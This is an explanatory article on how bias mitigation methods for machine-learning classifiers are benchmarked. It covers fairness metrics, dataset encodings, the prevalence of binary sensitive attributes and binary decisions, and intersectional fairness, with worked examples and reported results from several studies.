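# Benchmarking bias mitigation methods: the assumption of one binary sensitive attribute and binary outputs

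## Bias mitigation methods and how they are compared

Bias mitigation methods are algorithms that change the data, the training or the outputs of a machine learning model to reduce unfairness between groups of people. These models make or inform decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or which job candidates a recruiter sees. They learn from historical records and tend to reproduce whatever discrimination those records contain. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) gives the example of a recruitment tool at Amazon that worked against women because the company had hired so few women in the past.

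Researchers have proposed many bias mitigation methods. An earlier survey that Waller and colleagues discuss drew its methods from 234 papers. Papers that propose a new method usually report an experiment in which it outperforms some older ones, and very often the experiment involves two groups of people and a yes-or-no decision. How meaningful the result is depends on what the experimenters measured and how they set up the comparison.

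A classifier is a model that takes a description of a person and returns one outcome from a fixed list. The true label is the person's actual outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, and classifiers learn from past cases whose true labels are recorded. Most classifiers first compute a score (a soft output), usually the estimated probability that the label is favourable, and then compare it with a threshold to reach a decision (a hard output). A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, that researchers use to compare how a model treats different groups of people. Everyone with the same value of that attribute belongs to the same group.

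### Three notions of fairness

Let Y be the true label and Ŷ the decision, each equal to 1 when favourable and 0 otherwise, and let S be the sensitive attribute, with the values A and B. Three conditions recur throughout the literature:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B). Both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 1). Among people whose true label is favourable, both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate.
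- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = y) for y = 0 and for y = 1. Given the true label, the decisions have the same distribution in both groups.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. Equal opportunity requires both groups to have the same true positive rate, the share of qualified people the classifier selects. Equalized odds also requires them to have the same false positive rate, the share of unqualified people it selects. Real classifiers rarely meet these conditions exactly, so experimenters report a gap, the absolute difference between the two groups' rates.

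Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each. In A, 60 applicants are qualified and the classifier selects 45 of them, along with 5 of the 40 unqualified. In B, 40 are qualified and it selects 24 of them, along with 6 of the 60 unqualified.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 45/60 = 0.75 | 24/40 = 0.60 | 0.15 |
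| False positive rate | 5/40 = 0.125 | 6/60 = 0.10 | 0.025 |

The classifier violates all three conditions, though it treats unqualified applicants almost alike. A perfect classifier would select only the 60 qualified applicants in A and the 40 in B. Both error-rate gaps would fall to zero, but the gap in selection rate would stay at 0.20. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity because it rules out the ideal predictor whenever the groups differ in their share of favourable labels. They add that a firm could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. The first criticism is weaker where the labels themselves are biased, since a classifier that matches them perfectly reproduces the bias.

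Even with two groups, experimenters can report different numbers for the same fairness notion. Equalized odds involves two gaps, and Waller and colleagues describe methods that sum or average them, which gives 0.175 or 0.0875 in the example. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) uses the larger gap, 0.15. Some experimenters replace the difference in selection rates with a ratio, here 0.30/0.50 = 0.6.

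### Data, training and outputs

Bias mitigation methods can intervene at three points. Pre-processing methods alter the training data, for instance by reweighting or resampling records, to weaken the link between group and label. In-processing methods alter the training procedure, most simply by adding a penalty for the gap between groups to the training loss. Post-processing methods leave the trained model unchanged and alter its outputs, typically by setting a separate score threshold for each group.

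In the example, post-processing could lower the threshold for group B until the classifier selects 30 of B's 40 qualified applicants. B's true positive rate is then 0.75, the same as A's, so equal opportunity holds. But the lower threshold also lets in more unqualified applicants. If it lets in nine more, the classifier selects 15 of B's 60 unqualified applicants. The gap in false positive rate then grows from 0.025 to 0.125, while the gap in selection rate shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions over all 200 applicants, falls from 0.79 to 0.775. Whether the change is an improvement depends on which of these measures one cares about.

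Who can use a method also depends on the stage at which it intervenes. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) points out that an outside party cannot pre-process a private dataset, and that some post-processing methods require each person's group at decision time, which is often infeasible. With in-processing, changing the desired level of fairness typically means retraining the model.

### Running a comparison

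A comparison starts with a dataset that records features, true labels and the sensitive attribute. Of the 33 methods that Waller and colleagues examined, 32 used Adult, a set of records from the 1994 US census in which the task is to predict income. Some popular datasets leave little bias for a method to reduce. For *FFB*, a benchmark of in-processing methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary classifiers on a range of datasets and measured their bias. The selection rates of men and women differed by about 17 percentage points on Adult, but by only about 0.2 points on a newer census task, predicting who has moved house.

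The experimenter then splits the data into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, used to choose among settings, and a test set, used only for the reported results. Cruz and Hardt used 60% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Such details can change results by more than the effects under study. Han and colleagues found a spread of 0.17 in the accuracies that different papers had reported on Adult, which they attributed to inconsistent data preparation and splits.

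The experimenter then compares the new method with an untreated model and with existing methods, called baselines. The untreated model is the same kind of classifier without any mitigation, and it shows how unfair and how accurate the classifier is without intervention. Nearly every method has a setting for fairness strength, such as the weight on the penalty for unfairness or the largest gap the method allows. The experimenter runs each method at several strengths, repeats the runs with different random seeds or splits, and plots each result as a point, with accuracy on one axis and unfairness on the other.

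Joining the points for one method, each representing a model, gives its accuracy-unfairness curve. One model dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as fair, and strictly better on one of the two. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. Picking the frontier on the test set would favour models that did well there by chance, so careful experimenters pick it on validation data. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) selects the undominated classifiers on validation data, interpolates between neighbouring ones, measures the result on the test set at five levels of fairness violation, and averages over seeds.

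Comparisons of mitigation methods can end without a single winner. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) tested a new method, GFB, against four baselines on four datasets, using accuracy and the demographic parity gap. They summarised each trade-off curve by the area that its points dominate, where larger is better. GFB came first on Adult and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The baseline FairBiNN came first on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, and on COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records. Its lead on COMPAS was 0.841 to 0.816, with standard deviations over five runs of 0.074 and 0.038. The lead is smaller than either standard deviation, so it is weak evidence that FairBiNN is better on that dataset.

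The shapes of the curves on UTKFace are more informative. FairBiNN reached smaller gaps than GFB, but GFB was often more accurate over the range that both covered. A bank would therefore choose FairBiNN if it had to keep the gap very small and GFB if it could accept a moderate one. Defrance and colleagues build this choice into their benchmark by fixing a limit on the fairness violation and finding which method performs best below it.

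Curves cross like this because a method's accuracy depends on both the quality of its underlying model and how much accuracy it loses with each further reduction in the gap. A method with an excellent underlying model but a crude way of enforcing fairness is the most accurate when the fairness requirement is loose, and falls behind as the requirement tightens. Some methods meet strict requirements only by losing most of the model's usefulness. Cruz and Hardt found that one well-known pre-processing method, which learns a new representation of the data, achieved high fairness "at a steep accuracy cost".

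Comparing methods by single results can be misleading. Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier studies often compared methods built on different underlying models, and compared post-processing that closed the gap between groups completely with methods that only narrowed it. They propose "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and resets its group thresholds to maximise accuracy alone, recovering the underlying unconstrained model. Researchers can then compare the unconstrained versions of two methods directly, or post-process both to the same gap. When Cruz and Hardt did this on census data, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every size of gap. They tested tables of survey data, where standard models already produce very good scores, and did not test images or text.

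There is also a theoretical limit against which to hold the curves. For demographic parity with two groups, the most accurate classifier within a given gap selects a person when the true probability of a favourable label exceeds a threshold specific to the group. If A is the group with the higher selection rate, and π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population, the thresholds are

t_A = 1/2 + λ/(2π_A) and t_B = 1/2 − λ/(2π_B).

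With groups of equal size and λ = 0.05, the two thresholds are 0.55 and 0.45. Raising λ from zero moves them apart and traces the entire best possible curve. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use this result to estimate the best curve from probabilities and group membership alone. Many of the methods they tested fell short of the best attainable accuracy even with no fairness requirement, and they suspect overfitting. Whatever the cause, part of the distance between two curves may have nothing to do with fairness.

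### The binary setting

The formula for the thresholds, like most of these experiments, assumes one binary sensitive attribute, S ∈ {0, 1}, a binary true label, Y ∈ {0, 1}, and a binary decision, Ŷ ∈ {0, 1}. A model may produce a score first, but the final decision is yes or no. Unfairness is then a difference between two rates, or a pair of such differences for equalized odds. Han and colleagues state this restriction at the outset, and the formal set-up of Sharma and colleagues, from November 2026, is the same. Sakata and Fukuchi list it among their limitations and warn that with several outcomes or intersecting groups, the best classifier no longer has a simple threshold form.

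Measured fairness violations can change when the sensitive attribute has more than two groups. Cruz and Hardt ran their income task with the four largest racial groups in the data and again with only the two largest. The most accurate model had an equalized odds violation of 0.38 with four groups and 0.16 with two. Post-processing still matched or beat the other methods in both cases. However, this result covers one method on one family of datasets, with a single sensitive attribute and binary decisions. It doesn't show whether a ranking of methods from the binary setting would hold with several attributes, scores instead of decisions, or more than two outcomes.

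## Where the one-attribute, yes-or-no setting comes from

Most published experiments use the binary setting, but the counts supporting this are a few years old. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 papers on mitigation methods for tabular data, with a last search in July 2022. (Waller and colleagues cited an earlier version of the survey, which covered 234 papers.) Of the 341 papers, 324 contain experiments, and Hort and colleagues report that most of these use two groups and two labels, though they don't say how many. As exceptions, they cite five papers that measured fairness for attributes with more than two values and two that did so for more than two outcomes. Only 15 papers mentioned non-binary attributes as future work.

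In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 papers published between 2014 and June 2021. Of these papers, 69 used COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset that sorts defendants into six racial categories. Simson and colleagues could determine how 59 of the 69 treated race, and 53 of those 59 (90%) reduced the six categories to two groups. Of the 59, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups and one left the data unchanged. Only that last paper kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

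Simson and colleagues also checked papers from two conferences in 2023. Adult was still the most popular dataset and COMPAS the third, and researchers still studied mostly the same attributes. They did not recount the two-group encodings, so the 90% figure describes race in COMPAS only up to mid-2021.

The evidence since then consists of researchers' statements about their field. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, write that most fairness measures handle a single sensitive attribute, usually with two values. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, write that most mitigation methods apply only to binary classification. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, say that existing code and test protocols typically assume both restrictions.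 These researchers all argue for something broader, so they have a reason to stress these limits, but their accounts agree with the older counts.

The evidence is weaker for outputs than for attributes, because neither survey gives a figure for how often experiments go beyond yes-or-no decisions. Hort and colleagues give no count of multiclass experiments, and Waller and colleagues surveyed only binary classification.

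### Definitions and derivations

One proposed cause of this setting is how researchers define unfairness. Of the 20 fairness measures Bian and You tabulated, 14 cover only one attribute and 17 cover only two labels. Most of the familiar measures compare two rates.

Such a definition is easiest to apply to two groups, because the experimenter only has to subtract one rate from the other. With k groups there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare. The six racial categories in COMPAS give 15 gaps, and somebody has to decide how to turn them into a result. This can explain the habit of using two groups, but the definitions do not rule out more. According to Bian and You, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all extend to attributes with more than two values, while covering several attributes at once takes additional design work.

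Deriving a method is also easier when there is only one condition to enforce. Take demographic parity with K groups and C possible outcomes. Each outcome must be equally frequent in every group, which gives K − 1 equations per outcome. The frequencies within a group add up to one, so the equations for the last outcome follow from the others. That leaves

(K − 1)(C − 1)

independent equations. With two groups and two outcomes there is exactly one. With six groups and a three-way decision there are 5 × 2 = 10. Equalized odds imposes the same equations separately for each true label, so the binary setting has 2 and the larger problem, with three true labels, has 30.

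Each equation needs its own multiplier, like the λ in the threshold formula for demographic parity. With ten equations, whoever derives the method has to find a way to set ten multipliers together.

Simson and colleagues "speculate" that researchers choose the binary setting because new methods are more practical with two groups and benchmarking is more straightforward. The papers offer little evidence to test this. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers dealing with race from the first three years of a leading fairness conference, 2018 to 2020. Few of the papers explained how the racial categories were chosen, and fewer justified the choice. Some researchers call the two-group presentation a "notational convenience", which implies that the method extends to more groups. Simson and colleagues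 want them to state whether it does.

### Three datasets and their encodings

Datasets are a better documented cause, although they restrict the outcomes more than the groups. Three datasets are used much more often than the others. The table combines usage counts from Hort and colleagues with dataset sizes from Waller and colleagues.

| Dataset | Papers using it (of 324) | Records | Outcome | Common two-value encodings |
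|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 249 (77%) | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 or not | Men and women; White and non-White |
| COMPAS | 166 (51%) | 7,214 | Reoffends or not | African-American and Caucasian; African-American and everyone else |
| German Credit | 97 (30%) | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Men and women; older and younger |

The label in the Adult dataset is already binary, recording only whether a person earned more than $50,000. Hort and colleagues cite work by Ding and others showing that the measured fairness of models and mitigation methods depends on this threshold, and an experimenter who has only Adult cannot change it.

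Fairness researchers created the two racial groups in COMPAS experiments by reducing the dataset's six racial categories to two. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the dataset to investigate racial bias in a risk score that US courts use, and it covers people in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Simson and colleagues found eight ways of handling race, the most common being to keep only African-American and Caucasian defendants.

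The German Credit dataset lacks the information needed to determine a person's sex or gender, though many researchers believe that one of its columns reveals it. In the sample of Simson and colleagues, 10 of the 22 papers that used the dataset report taking sex or gender from it. Some published comparisons between men and women therefore use groups that can't be identified from the data.

Two-value encodings also differ from paper to paper. Simson and colleagues examined the consequences on Bank, a dataset of telemarketing calls by a Portuguese bank. Nine papers had used it in seven different ways, varying the version of the dataset, the sensitive attribute (age, job or marital status) and how they prepared the data. The papers that used age split people into two groups in three different ways.

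The team then trained 13 ordinary models on each of the seven variants and ranked them. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across variants, with an average rank correlation of 0.75. For fairness the average was 0.04, so knowing the fairest model in one variant barely helped predict the fairest in another. The team calls this fairness measure equalized odds, but the printed formula compares only true positive rates, which is equal opportunity. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable. A second experiment, with mitigation methods, again gave unstable fairness rankings. Since the variants differ in the attribute as well as the encoding, the result doesn't isolate the effect of how one divides people into two groups. It does show that naming the Bank dataset and saying there were two groups isn't enough to identify an experiment.

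### Toolkits and small groups

Toolkits could also spread the binary setting. If a function requires one privileged group (the one that historically does better) and one unprivileged group, a user with six groups has to pool or drop some before calling it. Toolkits also have wide reach. In March 2023, Hort and colleagues counted 13 mitigation methods in AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and four in Fairlearn. Of the 15 most cited papers in their survey, 10 have an implementation in a toolkit. They also observe that attributes in datasets are often already binary when users receive them. Their example, for which they cite AIF360, is COMPAS with "Caucasian" and "not Caucasian" instead of six categories.

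However, part of AIF360's interface handles more than two groups. Its "intersection" function accepts several sensitive attributes and computes a chosen metric for every combination of their values. The documentation's example applies it to sex and age in German Credit and returns the share of good credit labels in four groups, from 0.55 for younger women to 0.74 for older men. According to Simson and colleagues, nobody can recover these sex labels from the data. The function only measures, so reducing the gaps still requires a mitigation method that accepts four groups. Overall, there is good evidence that researchers get data already divided into two groups. It is plausible, but still an inference, that the interfaces themselves also lead researchers to run two-group experiments.

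Another motive for merging or dropping small groups is to get steadier numbers, since the rates for these groups are noisy. Simson and colleagues infer this motive because the missing groups are always the smaller ones. They also mention convenience and, in some cases, privacy.

At least one method has a documented difficulty with small groups. Monnier and colleagues add a penalty to training that measures how strongly the predictions depend on group membership. The program estimates this dependence from one batch of training records at a time, so every batch needs enough people from every group. On the Adult dataset, their method did somewhat less well for equal opportunity, which uses only people with a favourable label. They attribute this to unreliable estimates for small groups, particularly the non-White ones.

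### Reusing earlier experiments

The best documented cause is imitation, because researchers admit to it. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) used the two sensitive attributes that came with each dataset, "in line with previous fairness research". Hort and colleagues advise new authors to use at least Adult and COMPAS so that their results are easy to compare with existing work, even though they also report serious criticism of both datasets.

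The same is true of baselines. Of the methods in the 341 papers, 137 were used as a baseline in at least one other paper, but only 18 were used in eight or more. Papers that compare a new method with one of these 18 will usually do so in the setting where the baseline already has published results. Simson and colleagues call this a vicious cycle, in which a narrow choice of groups and datasets becomes standard because earlier papers made it.

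*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), a study of bias mitigation in language models, gives a more practical reason. It restricted its analysis of decisions to binary gender because that was the only sensitive attribute with consistent labels in all its datasets. The more datasets an experiment includes, the fewer attributes they are likely to share, so testing on more datasets tends to mean testing fewer attributes.

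### Limits of the mathematics, the code and the experiment

If a paper reports results only for men and women, its method may be unable to handle anything else. It is also possible that the method is more general than its code, or that nobody has tried anything else. Extending the results would take new theory in the first case, programming in the second, and only another run in the third.

Reweighing, a pre-processing method, is a case where the mathematics imposes no limit. It gives each training record a weight that depends on its group s and its label y:

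w(s, y) = P(S = s) · P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y)

Of the 200 applicants in the earlier example, 60 of the 100 in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B are qualified. A qualified applicant from A gets the weight 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 0.83, and a qualified applicant from B gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25. After weighting, qualified people make up half of each group. A third group or label would require more weights, but the formula would stay the same.

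The exponentiated gradient method, which Agarwal and others introduced, can handle any number of groups but requires labels of 0 or 1. Boubekraoui and colleagues explain it as a game between two parts of the algorithm. A "learner" trains a classifier on weighted records, and an "auditor" increases the weight of whichever fairness condition the classifier violates most. The two alternate until further rounds bring little improvement, and the result is a mixture of the classifiers trained along the way. Additional groups only add conditions for the auditor to check, but Boubekraoui and colleagues had to formulate new conditions to extend the method to more than two outcomes.

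It is sometimes unclear whether a method's mathematics restricts it to one attribute or nobody has worked out the extension yet. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compares eight mitigation methods but leaves one, LTDD, out of its experiments with several attributes because LTDD does not support them. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) excludes both LTDD and another method, FairGenerate, from a similar experiment, explaining that no appropriate way to generalise them was found.

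Often, though, the limit comes from the experiment rather than the method. The other seven methods in *Software Fairness Dilemma* did run with several attributes. Chen and colleagues applied 11 existing pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods to two attributes at once on five datasets, with 20 repetitions each. Researchers who tested these methods on only one attribute did so by choice. But the attributes in Chen and colleagues' experiment had two values each and the decisions were still yes or no, so it doesn't show that the same methods can handle six racial categories or three outcomes.

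Recent papers that try to go beyond this setting also test less than their methods allow. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) presents a method that accepts several attributes, but it reports the gap between groups for each attribute separately and acknowledges that this leaves combinations of attributes untested. Monnier and colleagues propose a measure that works for any number of groups and outcomes. They test it on eight groups in Adult, built from three two-valued attributes, with race again reduced to White and non-White. To compare their method with an older baseline, they used the 20 groups defined in that baseline's code, an exception to their own remark that existing code typically assumes two groups.

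### The case for the binary setting

Hort and colleagues accept that two groups and two outcomes can be the correct way to model a problem. For example, a lender that approves or refuses loans may want to know whether women fare worse than men. The answer is also easy to read because it is a single gap, whose sign shows which group does better.

Using only two groups also leaves more people in each. Chen and colleagues set aside 30% of COMPAS for testing, which gives a test set of about 2,160 people. Two equal groups would have 1,080 people each, and four would have 540. The real groups are far from equal, and there are so few Asian and Native American defendants that they barely show up in Simson and colleagues' chart of the full data. Two large groups are a reasonable place to start when first testing whether a new technique works at all.

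Reducing unfairness for one attribute may increase it for another. When Chen and colleagues used the 11 methods to reduce unfairness for one attribute, unfairness for the other rose in 57.5% of cases on average, and in as many as 88.3%. An experimenter who measures unfairness for only one attribute would miss this increase.

The setting also makes results easier to compare with earlier papers, but this advantage is smaller than it seems. Two results on COMPAS are comparable only if both experiments used the same two groups. The gap between African-American and Caucasian defendants differs from the gap between African-American defendants and everyone else. Readers can check which groups were used if the code is public, but Simson and colleagues found code for 39% of the experiments they examined.

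## More than two groups: categories, separate attributes and intersections

Experimenters who want to go beyond two groups first have to decide how to encode people's sensitive attributes. Defrance and colleagues distinguish binary, categorical and parallel formats, and treat intersections as a kind of category. Ordinary categories and intersections raise different problems, so it is clearer to separate them:

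- Binary format: one attribute with two values, S ∈ {0, 1}. Each person belongs to one of two groups.
- Categorical format: one attribute with k mutually exclusive values, S ∈ {1, …, k}. Each person belongs to exactly one of k groups.
- Parallel format: m attributes S₁, …, S_m, which the experimenter checks one at a time. Men are compared with women and Black people with White people, but never Black women with White men. Each person belongs to m groups at once.
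- Intersectional format: the same m attributes, with one group for every combination of values. If attribute j has k_j values, each person belongs to exactly one of k₁ × … × k_m groups.

The COMPAS dataset, with two sexes and six racial categories, shows how the formats differ in size. The last column gives the number of independent equations that demographic parity imposes on a yes-or-no decision.

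| Format | Groups | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Binary (race, reduced to two groups) | 2 | 1 |
| Categorical (race) | 6 | 5 |
| Parallel (sex and race) | 2 + 6 = 8 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Intersectional (sex and race) | 2 × 6 = 12 | 11 |

The intersectional format has five more equations than the parallel one. They concern interactions, meaning whether the difference between men and women is the same in every racial group.

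The intersectional format involves more groups but is often easier to program. An experimenter can relabel each combination as a category and use any method that accepts categories. In the parallel format the groups overlap, so the method needs code that can place one person in several groups. Of the ten methods in Defrance and colleagues' benchmark, nine accept categories and only two accept parallel attributes.

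### What merging hides

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and a classifier selects half of them.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 300 | 0.50 |
| Asian | 300 | 180 | 0.60 |
| Black | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |

An experimenter who merges the Asian and Black applicants gets 400 non-White applicants, of whom the classifier selects 200. Their selection rate of 0.50 equals that of White applicants, so the demographic parity gap is zero. Among the three original groups, the largest gap is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. A mitigation method that receives only the merged groups has no gap to correct, so the Black applicants' rate stays at 0.20.

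Other ways of reducing the three groups to two give different gaps. Comparing Black applicants with everyone else gives a gap of 0.33, and comparing Asian applicants with everyone else gives 0.14. Discarding the Asian applicants and comparing the other two groups gives 0.30. The gap changes even though the classifier and its decisions stay the same, so it matters that Simson and colleagues found eight different treatments of race in experiments on COMPAS.

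### Separate attributes and their combinations

Keeping every category of every attribute isn't always enough. Take four groups of equal size, formed from two sexes and two races, with these selection rates:

| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Women | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both sexes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Men and women have the same rate of positive predictions, and so do White and Black people, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity perfectly in the parallel format. In the intersectional format, the rates for White men and Black men, for example, differ by 0.6.

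*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. A classifier looks fair on each attribute separately but badly violates the same condition for some combination of attributes. Their example, which is more extreme than the table, is a classifier that selects every Black man and every White woman, and nobody else. The problem can arise without any intention to deceive, and Kearns and colleagues report similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025), which studies models that predict a number instead of a category, also found disparities between combinations of sex and race that were not visible when checking one attribute alone.

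A classifier that selects people at the same rate across all combinations of attributes also selects them at the same rate across the groups of each single attribute. More generally, no single-attribute group's selection rate deviates from the overall rate by more than the largest deviation among the intersections.

To prove this, let r be the overall selection rate and r_ab the rate for people of sex a and race b. Let w_ab be the share of people of sex a who are of race b. For each sex these shares add up to one, and the selection rate for that sex is the weighted average

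r_a = Σ_b w_ab r_ab.

Subtracting r from both sides gives

r_a − r = Σ_b w_ab (r_ab − r).

An average cannot be further from zero than the most extreme number in it, so

|r_a − r| ≤ max_b |r_ab − r|.

So for each sex, at least one combination within that sex deviates from the overall rate by at least as much as the sex as a whole does. The same holds for each race, which completes the proof. In the four-group example, the single attributes deviate by 0 and the combinations by 0.3.

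The argument works for any number of attributes. It also works for true positive rates if we count only people whose true label is favourable. It covers merged groups too, because the rate of a merged group is a weighted average of the rates of its parts. Foulds, Islam and colleagues show in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* that their criterion, which compares ratios of probabilities, also extends to any subset of the attributes.

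For the same predictions, the violation measured across intersections is always at least as large as the violation measured across parallel attributes, so a larger intersectional violation is not a finding in itself. Defrance and colleagues point this out for their own measure, which divides each deviation by the overall rate. Yet for one untreated model they report violations of 0.31 for intersections and 0.50 for parallel attributes. These numbers can't both be right if they describe the same decisions and the same people.

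### Small groups and large numbers of groups

The inequality can fail if the experimenter leaves out small combinations or gives them less weight. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's deviation by the group's share of the population. Suppose a classifier selects 60% of men and 40% of women, regardless of race, and all four combinations are equally common. Each sex scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, but each combination scores 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. An auditor who uses this measure should therefore check the single-attribute groups as well as the combinations.

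The weighting also makes a gap count for less when the group is small. In the loan example, Black applicants are 10% of the population and their selection rate is 0.30 below the overall rate, so they score 0.03. Asian applicants also score 0.03, because they are 30% of the population and their selection rate is 0.10 above the overall rate. With a permitted limit of 0.05, the classifier would pass, even though it selects Black applicants at less than half the overall rate.

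Kearns and colleagues use the weighting because nobody can estimate rates reliably for very small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats this as the central difficulty, because limited data on intersectional groups often makes it hard to verify whether a model is fair to them. For example, if a group has 25 people and a true selection rate of 0.5, its measured rate has a standard error of 0.1. Among 12 such groups, the largest gap between any two measured rates would average about 0.33, even though the true rates are equal.

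The number of groups is a further obstacle. Ten attributes with two values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete combinations. Including partial combinations, such as Black women of any age, gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups. Kearns and colleagues showed that finding the worst-treated group is equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. If the rule "Black man or White woman" predicts the decisions better than chance, it describes a group that the classifier treats differently.

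They proved that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, this problem has no efficient solution in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often solve it well enough in practice. Like the exponentiated gradient method, their mitigation method alternates between a learner and an auditor, but its auditor searches for the worst group instead of working through a fixed list. They ran it on a dataset about communities and crime with 18 sensitive attributes.

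*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) also avoids listing every group. Its program trains a classifier, finds the group with the largest violation, adds a condition for that group and trains again. It often needed fewer than ten conditions. Němeček and colleagues argue that the simple approach described above, relabelling each combination as a category, stops working with many attributes because most combinations contain too few people.

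### The attribute left out

An experimenter who measures attributes separately can miss gerrymandering. Chen and colleagues studied the effect of mitigating bias for only one attribute. They used Adult, COMPAS, a dataset on credit card default and two editions of a dataset on healthcare use. For each dataset, they trained four types of model and measured three gaps: demographic parity, equal opportunity, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

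In the first experiment, they applied each of the 11 methods to one attribute and measured unfairness for the other attribute. Ten combinations of dataset and attribute, four models and three measures give 120 scenarios per method. In another experiment, they gave each method both attributes at once and measured the largest gap between any two of the four intersectional groups, which gives 60 scenarios per method. All results are averages over the 20 repetitions.

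| Method | What it changes | Left-out attribute: unfairness rises | Left-out attribute: large, significant rise | Intersections: unfairness falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights of training records | 49.1% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | Feature values | 54.2% | 1.7% | 68.3% |
| Fair-SMOTE | Training records, by adding synthetic ones | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | Training objective | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% |
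| Adversarial Debiasing | Training, with a second model that guesses the attribute | 64.2% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Prejudice Remover | Training, with a penalty | 70.8% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Equalized Odds Processing | Decisions | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% |
| Calibrated Equalized Odds | Decisions | 37.5% | 4.2% | 61.7% |
| Reject Option Classification | Decisions near the threshold | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
| MAAT | Combines a fair model with an accurate one | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% |
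| FairMask | Sensitive attributes in the test data | 50.0% | 18.3% | 93.3% |

On average, the methods worsen fairness for the left-out attribute in 57.5% of scenarios, but a method with no real effect on that attribute would still make it slightly worse about half the time by chance. The share of scenarios with a large and statistically significant increase in unfairness is more informative. It averages 29.1%, but the differences between methods matter more than the average. Reweighing and Disparate Impact Remover rarely cause such increases, while Meta Fair Classifier, Reject Option Classification and Fair-SMOTE cause them in more than 60% of scenarios.

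The harm can arise with Reject Option Classification, which takes the cases the model is least certain about and gives favourable decisions to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group. When the method is applied to sex, many of the uncertain cases are non-White men and White women, according to Chen and colleagues. Both belong to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. The method then rejects more non-White men and accepts more White women, which widens the gap between the races.

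Chen and colleagues also suggest that the harm is smaller when the advantaged groups of the two attributes overlap more. Across the ten combinations of dataset and attribute, they found a correlation of −0.64 between overlap and the share of scenarios with harm. This evidence is thin because the ten points come from only five datasets, and in all of them the two attributes are almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10.

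Giving a method both attributes helps in many cases, but some methods that accept two attributes do little to improve fairness across the intersections of those attributes. MAAT reduced the demographic parity gap between intersections by 0.041 on average, while Meta Fair Classifier increased it by 0.192. A benchmark that records only whether a method runs with several attributes would not show this difference.

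Average accuracy fell by about the same amount with one attribute (2.1%) as with two (2.4%). Precision (how often a prediction of a given outcome is right) fell by 2.3% with one attribute and 11.3% with two. Recall (the share of cases with that outcome that the model finds) rose by 1.3% with one and 11.0% with two. Chen and colleagues conclude that reporting accuracy alone is inadequate.

With two attributes, seven of the 11 methods show almost the same shift, with precision falling by 0.09 to 0.11 and recall rising by 0.07 to 0.10. These methods work in very different ways, and most of them hardly changed either measure with one attribute, so the shift may come from how the team scored the two-attribute runs rather than from the second attribute.

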